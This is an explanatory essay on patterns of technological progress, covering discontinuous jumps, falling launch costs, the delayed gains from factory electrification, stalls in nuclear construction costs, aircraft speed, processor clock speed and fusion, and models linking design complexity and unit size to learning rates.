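The Wrights' longest flight in December 1903 covered 260 metres. By October 1905 they had flown 39 kilometres, about 150 times as far, mostly because of better controls and more practice. This jump in what an aeroplane could do came from combining gradual improvements in engines with new knowledge of how to fly.

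The clearest jump in the rate of progress in aircraft speed came in 1956, half a century after the Wrights' first flight. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of historical records in many technologies, found that the airspeed record rose by about 16 miles per hour each year until then. In 1956 a British research jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke the record by a margin equal to 19 extra years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by about 129 miles per hour each year until 1976, when it stopped rising. Propellers lose efficiency near the speed of sound, and jet engines with thin, swept wings removed that limit.

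### Space launch

NASA engineer Harry Jones estimated in 2018 that reaching low Earth orbit cost an average of $18,500 per kilogram between 1970 and 2000, with little improvement during that time. In 2010, SpaceX advertised its Falcon 9 rocket at roughly $5,000 per kilogram. SpaceX did not fly a used booster, the rocket's large first stage, until 2017, so most of the drop in price came before reuse, from simpler designs, in-house manufacturing and fixed-price contracts.

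The Space Shuttle was partly reusable too, yet Brown (2026) puts the cost of reaching orbit in its era at about $55,000 per kilogram. Brown warns that the Shuttle and Falcon figures aren't directly comparable, because the usual Shuttle figure spreads the cost of a government programme over its flights, while the Falcon figure is a commercial price. Still, the Shuttle needed lengthy repairs after every flight and flew only 135 times in 30 years, about as many times as Falcon 9 flew in 2024 alone. Reuse saves money only when the vehicle needs little work between flights and has enough customers.

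Nexithon Technologies' *The Launch-Price Paradox* (2026) gives a current list price of about $69.85 million for a Falcon 9 carrying 22,000 kilograms, or $3,175 per kilogram. But the rocket can lift that much only if SpaceX discards the booster. If the booster keeps enough fuel to land, the rocket carries about 17,500 kilograms, which raises the price to about $4,000 per kilogram. Small payloads on shared flights cost more, at $7,000 per kilogram in 2026. That is up from $5,000 in 2019, although general inflation accounts for most of the rise.

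SpaceX seems to have kept much of the saving from reuse. One of its directors said in 2020 that a Falcon 9 launch cost the company about $28 million, less than half the list price. Customers have few alternatives, and Nexithon Technologies reports that SpaceX's competitor Rocket Lab has raised the price of its Neutron rocket from $55 million to $70 million before its first flight. SpaceX is also winding down Falcon 9, and Russell (2026), in *The Era of Cheap, Price-Per-Kilo Launch is Over, Launchers Say*, reports that its competitors want to set prices differently. Launch prices are a poor guide to changes in cost, as solar panel prices were during the polysilicon shortage.

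Over a longer period, launch costs look less like a plateau followed by a jump. A study covered by Choi (2026), in *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960*, found a 96% fall in about six decades, or roughly 5% a year. Space Daily's *Rocket launch costs are falling faster than steamship freight did* (2026) reports that the price per kilogram fell by 21.2% with each doubling of total cargo, which is close to the learning rate for solar modules. But total cargo has doubled only about 13 or 14 times since 1960, or about once every five years, whereas solar production doubled every 2.2 years.

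Launch costs may therefore have been nearly flat for decades partly because so little went into space. A single line fitted to 60 years of data can also hide a real plateau and a real drop, so the learning rate doesn't show that SpaceX merely continued an old trend. Dexter (2026), in *В 2040 году отправить килограммовую «посылку» в космос можно будет*, gives a price of $87,000 per kilogram in 1960 and forecasts $300 for 2040. If the price falls 21.2% each time total cargo doubles, going from about $3,500 to $300 would take ten more doublings, or a thousandfold increase in total cargo in 14 years. With less cargo than that, the learning rate would have to rise for the price to reach $300.

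### Factory electrification

Electric power reached factories long before it improved them. Thomas Edison opened central power stations in London and New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Their share passed half around 1920. The economic historian Paul David, who examined this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), found that manufacturing productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s.

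In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, which were connected by belts to each machine. Engineers put machines close to the shafts, often on several floors, and the whole system had to turn even if only a few machines were in use. Many factories that adopted electricity early replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but changed little about how the work was done.

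The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, and a breakdown no longer stopped a whole floor. Without heavy overhead shafts, factories could be built more lightly and on a single storey, with better lighting and cranes for moving materials. But a company with a sound old factory had little reason to abandon it, and architects and engineers needed time to learn the new layouts. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and regional grids had to spread.

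David attributed roughly half of the 1920s acceleration in factory productivity to the growth of electric motors. This is a statistical association, and other changes, such as higher wages and better management, may have encouraged both motors and productivity. The delay is easier to establish than the exact share. A forecaster tracking only generators and motors would have seen decades of progress before factory productivity jumped, and could not have explained the delay without looking at the factory buildings.

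### How often do technologies jump?

The cases above are famous, so they say little about how often jumps happen. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched for jumps more systematically. It measured each one by how many years ahead of the previous trend the new result came:

D = (y₂ − y₁)/r − (t₂ − t₁)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the old and new records, t₁ and t₂ are their dates, and r is the past rate of progress per year. In AI Impacts' example, a record was 600 five years ago, had been rising by two a year, and is now 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the past rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same formula works with logarithms.

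The group examined 38 trends and found jumps of at least ten years in 20 of them. Many of the trends were noisy or had few data points, so the group also judged whether each jump was clearly outside the earlier pattern. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that caused a clear jump of more than a century.

| Event | Measure | Size of jump, in years |
|---|---|---|
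| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
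| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some jumps happened because steady progress on one measure suddenly began to affect another. The 1903 Wright Flyer was about as fast as an ocean liner but could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes got faster every year without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, until they had enough range in 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners.

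Ballistic missiles had to produce a jump for a related reason. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range R determines how fast it must travel. If we ignore air resistance and the Earth's curvature, the lowest launch speed that reaches R gives a horizontal speed of √(gR/2). For a 1,600-mile crossing, this is about 7,000 knots, while the fastest aeroplane on AI Impacts' list of Atlantic crossings flew at 288 knots. Grace points out that someone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

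Nuclear weapons came from new physics, and the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance below about 90 kelvin, came from a new class of material. The energy per kilogram of the best conventional explosives had risen about fourfold in a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much. But AI Impacts found no clear drop in the cost of an explosion of a given size.

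Other jumps mainly required someone willing to pay. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Eastern about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and it lost money for years. Germany built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, sacrificing accuracy and payload. A measure can jump because nobody had cared enough to push it before. Of the 88 jumps of ten years or more, 73 were in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are useful but not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship.

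The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to earlier data. AI Impacts put the Great Eastern about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. A hyperbolic curve, which rises ever more steeply towards a particular date, fits the earlier ships better and reduces the jump to 11 or 13 years.

This measure could miss DNA sequencing, which AI Impacts did not include. At the pre-2008 rate of progress, no quarterly figure from 2008 is more than about four years ahead of the previous one, well below the ten-year minimum. If NHGRI had published figures only for October 2007 and October 2011, the same progress would count as a jump of about 16 years. Infrequent data can therefore make a change in the rate of progress look like a sudden leap.

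Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For instance, the highest temperature at which any material was known to superconduct had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, then began rising by 5.7 kelvin a year. A jump may therefore be a warning of faster progress to come, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

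These frequencies do not apply to technology in general. AI Impacts collected about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, partly by offering a reward, and then chose measures that seemed likely to show a jump, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. About a third of the trends contained a clear jump of more than a century. The share should be lower, perhaps much lower, for similar trends chosen at random. Even in this sample, such jumps accounted for only 14% of total progress on average. Particle accelerators, telecommunications and chess programs all improved without a jump of ten years or more.

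### What happens before and after a major advance?

Drawing on the same research, Korzekwa (2022) proposes in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that new technologies are usually almost useless at first but then improve quickly. The first transatlantic telegraph failed after about three weeks, and the 1919 transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing in Ireland. Later, when optical fibre arrived, telecommunications performance began doubling every two years instead of every six. Korzekwa also thinks that lesser-known advances usually come before a famous one, and that experts often disagree about what will work until someone succeeds. He estimates a roughly 50% chance that at least one of these patterns is mostly wrong.

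Readers of the essay objected that its examples came mostly from the search for jumps, so it offers little evidence about technologies that improved more smoothly, such as computers and mobile phones. The objection is sound, and Korzekwa himself names computer hardware as a counterexample to the idea that progress speeds up after a major advance.

Another objection was that a historian can find almost any pattern by choosing the measure, the period and the "first version" after seeing the data. Thomas Savery sold a steam pump around 1700, Thomas Newcomen built a more useful engine in 1712, and steam locomotives came only after 1800. Whether the steam engine improved quickly after its invention depends on which of these counts as the invention. A forecaster can reduce this problem by choosing the measure and the starting point in advance, but AI Impacts often chose its measures because someone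 had already noticed a jump.

One critic argued that physics is a better guide than past trends. Measurements of atomic masses in the early 20th century showed roughly how much energy atomic nuclei could release, which nobody could have predicted from the slow improvement of chemical explosives. This is a good argument about the possible size of a jump, but physics was much less useful for predicting its timing. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission five years later, and the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945.

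## Why do some technologies stop improving?

In 1954, 21 years after Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power, a Soviet reactor at Obninsk began supplying electricity to a grid. Two decades later, reactors in several countries were becoming more expensive even as their builders gained experience. Aircraft speeds, processor clock speeds and the performance of fusion experiments also rose quickly for decades and then stalled, each for a different reason.

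### Nuclear power

France built 58 pressurised water reactors (PWRs) between 1971 and 1999, and their construction costs rose even though costs should have been more likely to fall there than anywhere else. One state utility, EDF, ordered the reactors in batches of nearly identical design under stable rules. *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000* (Grubler, 2009) had no accounts for individual reactors to draw on, so it spread EDF's total spending in each year over the capacity then under construction. In 1998 francs, a kilowatt of capacity cost about 4,200 in 1974, 7,000 in 1984, 10,000 in 1990 and 14,500 for the last four reactors, roughly 3.5 times the starting figure. Across 24 sets of assumptions, the increase ranged from 3 to 4.2 times.

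Between 1983 and the end of the programme, France's cumulative nuclear capacity roughly doubled from 30 gigawatts, and the cost per kilowatt also roughly doubled. That is a learning rate of about −100%, compared with 20 to 24% for solar modules. In his journal article *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), Grubler called this a case of "negative learning by doing".

Grubler blames changes in design more than safety rules. EDF moved from 900- to 1,300-megawatt reactors to save money through economies of scale, but the larger sites were more complex and took longer to finish. Manufacturers also replaced parts of the original American design with French ones, and the last four reactors had an entirely new French design. The average construction time rose from 63 months for the first series to 126 months for the last. Planners had also overestimated demand. In 1973 they expected France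 to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430. EDF had ordered too many reactors, so it stretched out construction to keep skilled teams together.

His reconstruction probably exaggerates the increase. In 2012 the French national audit office published construction costs ranging from about €1,070 per kilowatt for the first plant to €2,060 for the most expensive (in 2010 euros), slightly less than double. Using these figures, the economists Lina Escobar-Rangel and François Lévêque found in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* that larger designs cost more, but that costs fell among reactors of the same size and type. French builders were therefore learning, but EDF kept changing the reactor designs.

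Costs rose much faster in the US, by 10 to 15% a year at worst, according to Grubler. The most expensive American reactor to open in 1989 cost almost $14,000 per kilowatt in 1994 dollars, roughly five times as much as the last French reactors.

South Korea is the main counterexample. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). Korean costs fell by roughly 1 to 2% a year as the country built a series of reactors to a standard design. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank that favours nuclear power. The institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* calls the idea that builders get worse with practice an extraordinary claim with little support from any other field.

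In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) accused Lovering and her co-authors of cherry-picking data and including misleading figures for early experimental and demonstration reactors. Small prototypes cost a lot per kilowatt, so starting the series with them makes later reactors look cheaper by comparison. Koomey and his colleagues also objected to the use of overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction.

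Interest matters most when construction is slow. If a utility spends evenly over T years and pays interest at a rate r, the cost at completion is the overnight cost multiplied by

(e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

At 7% a year, interest adds about 21% to the cost of a reactor that takes 63 months to build and 48% to one that takes 126 months. Overnight costs exclude this interest, so they understate how much delays raised costs in France and the US. They are less misleading for South Korea, where reactors typically took about five years. The objection about prototypes is also weak there, because the country began with a commercial reactor bought from an American company. The decline in Korean costs looks real, but it was slow and happened in one country with an unusually steady building programme.

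In the same data set, Lang (2017, *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*) found that costs in the seven countries switched from falling quickly to rising quickly in the late 1960s and 1970s. Prototypes may account for some of the early fall. The rise began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so the stricter rules that followed can't be its only cause.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) breaks down the rising cost of reactors with the kind of cost equation that Jessika Trancik's group had used for solar panels and batteries. More than half of the US increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as engineering and supervision. MIT News also reported the surprising finding that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one.

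The team looked most closely at the containment building, the thick shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. In simplified form, its cost is

cost = V · (m + w/λ)

where V is the volume of the walls, m is the cost of materials per cubic metre, w is the hourly wage, and λ is the volume that a worker completes in an hour. If λ halves, the cost of labour doubles even when the walls and wages stay the same. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, mainly because of falling productivity on site, and safety rules explain only part of the increase. At recent American plants, productivity was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected. Two reactors that opened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost about $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion.

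### Aircraft speed

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed record (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Deperdussin | Piston | 127 |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C | Piston | 267 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 469 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 606 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet with afterburner | 1,132 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12 | Jet, partly working as a ramjet | 2,070 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet, partly working as a ramjet | 2,193 |

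The airspeed record rose 3.7-fold in the 26 years to 1939 and 4.4-fold in the next 26. In the 61 years since 1965 it has risen by 6%.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes this history as three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limit and a better one replaced it. In this account, the last generation, the ramjet, which uses its own forward speed to compress incoming air, reached its limit at about 3,500 kilometres per hour (2,200 mph), and nobody had enough reason to develop a successor. The lack of a reason is a stronger explanation than the engine's limit, because ramjets can work at well over that speed, and in 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane that a bomber carried aloft, reached 4,520 mph. The X-15 doesn't appear in the table because the official record requires an aircraft to take off under its own power.

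Speed does become more expensive, partly because of heat. Air that an aircraft brings to a stop at its nose warms to a temperature of

T₀ = T · (1 + 0.2·M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin and M is the Mach number, the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. In the thin air where fast jets fly, T is about 217 kelvin, or −56 °C. At Mach 2, T₀ is about 117 °C, which aluminium can stand. At Mach 3.2 it is close to 390 °C, so Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly from titanium. This made the aircraft very expensive, but an air force could afford a few dozen. Later, spy satellites took over much of the SR-71's work and better missiles made speed less useful to bombers.

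Airlines had to sell tickets. The Anglo-French Concorde entered service in 1976, cruised at about Mach 2 and crossed from London to New York in around three and a half hours, half the usual time. The power formula for the Wright Flyer, divided by speed, gives the energy an aircraft needs to travel one metre:

E = m·g / (η · L/D)

Concorde's lift-to-drag ratio at Mach 2 was about 7, compared with about 17 for a Boeing 747. It also weighed about 1.9 tonnes per passenger at take-off, roughly twice as much as a 747. Its engines were more efficient at cruising speed, which partly offset these disadvantages, but it still burned three to four times as much fuel per passenger.

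Concorde's sonic boom cut the market further. The US banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and Concorde didn't have the range to cross the Pacific without stopping. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes, but only the national airlines of Britain and France flew them, 14 in all. Development costs had grown from about £150 million to more than £1 billion, and so few sales could never repay them. Concorde last flew in 2003.

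Airliners kept improving in ways that passengers would pay for. The 747 first flew three weeks before Concorde, carried about four times as many people and made long flights much cheaper. New airliners' fuel use per passenger-kilometre fell by almost half between the late 1960s and 2014, while their cruising speed stayed at about 560 mph. The market for faster flights could still grow, because in June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered American regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land, but lifting the ban would not reduce the amount of fuel that supersonic aircraft burn.

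### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. Intel's 8086 of 1978 ran at 5 megahertz, and its fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3,800, an increase of 29% a year. Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024 reached 6,200 megahertz in short bursts, an increase of about 2.5% a year since 2004, whereas growth at the earlier rate would have taken it past 500,000.

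For three decades chipmakers had followed a recipe that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM set out in 1974. A transistor that switches on and off uses power

P = C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage, and f is the clock speed. Suppose every dimension shrinks to 0.7 times its old length and the voltage falls in proportion. The transistor can then switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its capacitance falls to 0.7 times the old value and V² to about half, so its power also falls to about half. But twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, so the chip gives off no more heat than before. This is Dennard scaling, and it gave each generation of chips more transistors and a faster clock at no cost in heat.

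It ended because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor needs a threshold voltage to switch on, and some current leaks through even when it is off. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts can raise the leakage tenfold, and lowering it by 180 millivolts a thousandfold. By about 2004, leakage made up a large part of a chip's power use, and designers could not lower the voltage much below one volt.

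If the voltage stays the same while transistors shrink and the clock speeds up 1.4-fold, each transistor uses the same power as before. Twice as many fit in the same area, so that area gives off twice the heat. After three generations, it would give off eight times the heat. The Pentium 4 already used more than 100 watts, and Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version in October 2004.

Transistors kept shrinking, though. Intel's 2004 Pentium 4 had about 1.1 million of them per square millimetre. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip for training AI models, has about 98 million. Density therefore grew by 28% a year, almost the same rate at which clock speed had grown. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip instead of making one processor faster. The first dual-core desktop chips went on sale in 2005. The H100 has about 17,000 simple arithmetic units running at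 less than two gigahertz, about half the Pentium 4's clock speed.

How much this helps depends on the program. If a share p of the work can run in parallel on n processors, the program speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Under Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, the part of a program that can't run in parallel limits how much extra processors can speed it up. When 90% of the work can run in parallel, 16 processors make the program 6.4 times as fast, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast. Progress did stall for software that must work one step at a time, because it can't use the extra processors. The computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson estimate that single-processor performance grew by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, but by only 3.5% a year after 2015. The stall had very little effect on graphics and neural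 networks, which consist mostly of calculations that don't depend on each other.

### Nuclear fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel has to be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, measured progress since the 1950s by the triple product:

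n · T · τ

Here n is the density of the plasma, T is its temperature, and τ is the energy confinement time, a measure of how slowly it loses heat. Temperature is usually given in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and one keV is about 11.6 million degrees. The table gives results from *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) for tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold the plasma with magnets. The SPARC figure is calculated from the projected density, temperature and confinement time.

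| Tokamak | Year | Triple product (10¹⁸ keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 0.02 |
| PLT, US | 1976 | 3.2 |
| Alcator A, US | 1978 | 24 |
| Alcator C, US | 1984 | 120 |
| JET, UK | 1991 | 610 |
| TFTR, US | 1995 | 790 |
| JET, UK | 2021 | 220 |
| SPARC, US (projected) | 2027 | about 6,200 |
| ITER, France (projected) | 2039 | 7,400 |

The tokamak record more than doubled every year between 1969 and 1978. Growth then slowed to about 23% a year until 1995, and no tokamak has beaten the record since.

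Physicists could raise the triple product by building larger machines, because heat takes longer to escape from a wider plasma. The confinement time grows very roughly with the square of the width, while volume grows with the cube, so confining heat ten times as long through size alone would take a machine about three times as wide, with about 32 times the volume. In their 2021 paper, Wurzel and Hsu note that several types of fusion experiment improved quickly and then slowed near breakeven, the point where fusion releases as much energy as the heating delivers. The usual explanation is that the machines had become extremely expensive. Wurzel and Hsu put the cost of ITER, which 35 countries are building, at more than $25 billion.

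Tokamak researchers spent decades waiting for one machine, ITER, which should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Construction began in 2010. The project planned first plasma for 2018, then postponed it to 2025. It now plans to start fusion with deuterium alone in 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). By July 2026 engineers had installed six of the nine sections of the reactor's core, the sixth almost six months early. The last should be installed in about a year, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

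Researchers still made progress in the meantime. In 2023, JET released 69 megajoules in a single fusion experiment, a record at the time. The energy gain (the fusion energy divided by the heating energy) was only 0.37, compared with 0.63 in 1997. But JET's operators were aiming for long, steady operation and practising for ITER, not trying to break the record for gain.

Breakeven came from a different approach. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California squeezes a small capsule of fuel with lasers.

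| Date of NIF experiment | Energy gain |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | 0.03 |
| February 2021 | 0.09 |
| August 2021 | 0.69 |
| December 2022 | 1.5 |
| April 2025 | 4.13 |

The triple product at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) was the same in August 2021 as in June 2017, yet the fusion energy rose 27-fold. By 2021 the fuel was hot enough for its own fusion reactions to heat it further. Once this happens, the fuel also blows apart sooner. That shortens the confinement time, which is one factor in the triple product, so the triple product stops being a useful measure. A forecaster who followed only that number would have missed a major fusion advance.

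NIF is still far from working as a power station. Its gain is calculated using only the laser light that reaches the target, about two megajoules, not the roughly 300 megajoules of electricity that the lasers use. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical plant would need a gain of at least 100 with lasers, or 20 with magnets.

The long wait for a better tokamak may soon end without ITER. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, is finishing a much smaller machine called SPARC. Its magnets use a close relative of YBa₂Cu₃O₇, the superconductor that caused the jump of 1987, and reach 12.2 tesla, compared with 5.3 for ITER. For a given design, fusion power per cubic metre grows with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so SPARC could in principle produce about 28 times as much power as ITER from the same volume. SPARC should hold its heat for only a fifth as long as ITER, but its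 plasma should be four times as dense.

World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports that the company has raised $4 billion in total, a small fraction of ITER's cost. In August 2026, the company expected to switch SPARC on "in coming months", according to Shankland's *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026). Company forecasts in this field deserve some caution, since in 2021 Wurzel and Hsu expected SPARC in 2025.

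### Which stalls could people have foreseen?

| Main cause of the stall | Example | What kept improving | Would more money have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Clock speed | Number of transistors and processors | Very little |
| Rising complexity and regulation | Nuclear construction costs | Reactors of an unchanged design | Only if spent on repeating one design |
| Missing demand | Aircraft speed | Fuel use and ticket prices | Yes, but few people would have paid for the result |
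| Long wait for one large machine | Tokamaks | Laser fusion | Probably |

These causes overlap. Fusion budgets shrank in the 1980s and 1990s partly because cheap oil reduced demand for fusion. Heat made supersonic airliners expensive before customers rejected them. A material that never gets cheaper, such as coal, can also hold back progress.

The pause in tokamak records was the easiest to predict. The US closed TFTR in 1997, and nobody had started building ITER. Anyone who knew this could have expected at least ten years without a new record. Someone who had only the data and extrapolated at 23% a year would have wrongly predicted that tokamaks would reach ITER's target in about 2006. The length of the delay was much harder to predict, and ITER's own managers repeatedly got it wrong.

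Engineers also knew why clock speeds would stall, but not when. Dennard's 1974 paper noted that leakage would not shrink along with everything else. In February 2001 Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warned that if the trend in chip power continued, processors would soon give off as much heat per square centimetre as a nuclear reactor. Yet later that year the chip industry's official roadmap still projected clock speeds of more than 11 gigahertz by 2010.

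Sonic booms and high fuel use were known problems with supersonic airliners before Concorde flew. In 1964 the US government sent fighter jets over Oklahoma City to produce more than 1,200 sonic booms in six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with them. Engineers could also calculate how much extra fuel the airliners would burn. Airlines still took options on them, perhaps because fuel was cheap and they feared that rivals would fly faster. They had little reason to expect the oil crisis, which made an already weak business hopeless.

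In the 1960s, utilities expected larger nuclear reactors to be cheaper per kilowatt, and few people predicted that construction costs would rise. EDF's forecasters noticed the rise once it had begun. In 1976 they expected a kilowatt of capacity to cost less than 6,500 francs in 1985 (in 1998 francs). Two years later they raised the forecast to about 7,800 francs, almost exactly Grubler's estimate of the actual cost. But they kept expecting the next, larger design to reverse the trend, and none of the designs did.

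## What distinguishes technologies that keep improving?

EDF tried to make nuclear power cheaper by building larger reactors, but its costs rose. Solar manufacturers made billions of panels, each small enough for two people to lift, and their costs fell. To find general explanations for such differences, researchers have studied how a product's parts depend on each other, how large and how standard its units are, which earlier inventions it builds on, and how much research goes into it.

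### Parts that depend on each other

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, treat a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost, and assume that engineers improve it by trial and error. Each attempt has four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find every component whose cost depends on it. There are d of these, including the component itself.
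3. Draw new costs for all d components at random.
4. Keep the new costs if they add up to less than the old ones. Otherwise discard them all.

If d is 1, every component can change alone. Suppose a component's cost c lies between 0 and 1, and a new version's cost is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The chance that the new version is cheaper is then c, and the average saving when it is cheaper is c/2. At a cost of 0.1, one attempt in ten succeeds, and at 0.01, only one in a hundred. Cost therefore falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts.

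When a change affects several components, a lucky draw for one is no use if its neighbours become more expensive by a larger amount. The chance of success now shrinks in proportion to c^d, so with d = 3, halving the cost makes success eight times rarer. In the long run, cost follows

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how rare cheap versions of a single component are, and equals 1 if all costs are equally likely. If attempts grow in proportion to cumulative production, this is Wright's law with b = 1/(γd), and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−1/(γd)).

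| γd | Learning rate | Increase in total attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2-fold |
| 2 | 29% | 4-fold |
| 3 | 21% | 8-fold |
| 5 | 13% | 32-fold |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024-fold |

The number of components in a technology doesn't affect its long-run learning rate. A machine with thousands of components can improve as fast as one with ten, provided that changing a component affects equally few others in both machines.

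In real designs, some components have more connections than others. A component can get cheaper when engineers change it directly or when they change another part that affects it, and the easiest of these routes determines how fast it improves. The slowest component then determines how fast the whole technology improves. McNerney and colleagues simulated a design of seven components in which one could improve only through changes that affected four components at once. That component came to make up most of the cost, and the total fell in rare, large steps. When four components were equally slow, their random improvements averaged out and the cost fell smoothly. A progress curve can therefore stay flat for a long time until a single improvement succeeds, even if the technology is nowhere near a limit.

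The model fits solar panels fairly well. A manufacturer can often change the metal paste or the glass without redesigning everything else, although the thin wafers from early wire saws broke more often in later steps. Solar's learning rate of 20 to 24% corresponds to a γd of about 2.5 to 3, but this value is only fitted to the learning rate, because γ is very hard to measure separately. McNerney and colleagues suggested testing the model by comparing engineers' charts of which parts affect which others with the cost histories of many technologies, but they didn't do this themselves. They warned that a coarse chart and a detailed one of the same machine could give different values for d.

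In a nuclear plant, a larger core affects the pumps, the pipes, the containment building and the safety analysis, so the model correctly implies that reactors should improve more slowly than solar panels. But it can't explain why reactors became more expensive. Step 4 rejects every change that raises the cost, so even a γd of 100 gives a learning rate slightly above zero. EDF couldn't reject changes this way because it found out what a new design cost only after years of building it.

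Modelling innovation as random search also leaves out most of what researchers do. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* criticises this family of models for ignoring the exchange between science and technology. This omission is serious for solar power, because Kavlak and colleagues attributed 59% of the fall in module cost to research. The model also adds up the costs of separate parts, whereas a more efficient solar cell lowers the cost per watt of every part at once.

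### Small, standard units

Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, call a technology granular if it comes in small, cheap units that buyers can add one at a time, and lumpy if it comes in large, expensive ones. Among the energy technologies they compared, those with smaller units tended to have higher learning rates, and unit size, plotted on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 33% of the variation.

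The usual learning rate mixes the effect of making more units with the effect of making each unit bigger. Wilson and colleagues therefore also calculated how much costs fell with each doubling in the number of units, after removing the savings from larger units. Size again accounted for 33% of the variation. *Demand technologies show high learning rates*, a chart of 41 technologies from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, shows a trend in the same direction. It is based on *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* by Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan (2020), whose sample probably overlaps with that of Wilson and colleagues.

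A plausible reason for the pattern is that smaller units give manufacturers more chances to learn. France's 58 reactors can produce roughly 60 gigawatts, and building them took about six doublings of cumulative production from the first unit. Matching that peak output with 400-watt solar panels would take 150 million panels, or about 27 doublings. Most of those panels would be identical to the one before, so they wouldn't be new experiments. But a factory can try a new paste on a few hundred cells and measure the result within days, while a French reactor took five to ten years to build.

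Wilson and colleagues also found that cost overruns in 350 electricity projects tended to increase with project size for hydroelectric, nuclear and fuel-burning plants, but decrease with size for solar and wind. Even a large solar farm is made of small panels, which suggests that the size of the repeated unit matters more than the size of the project.

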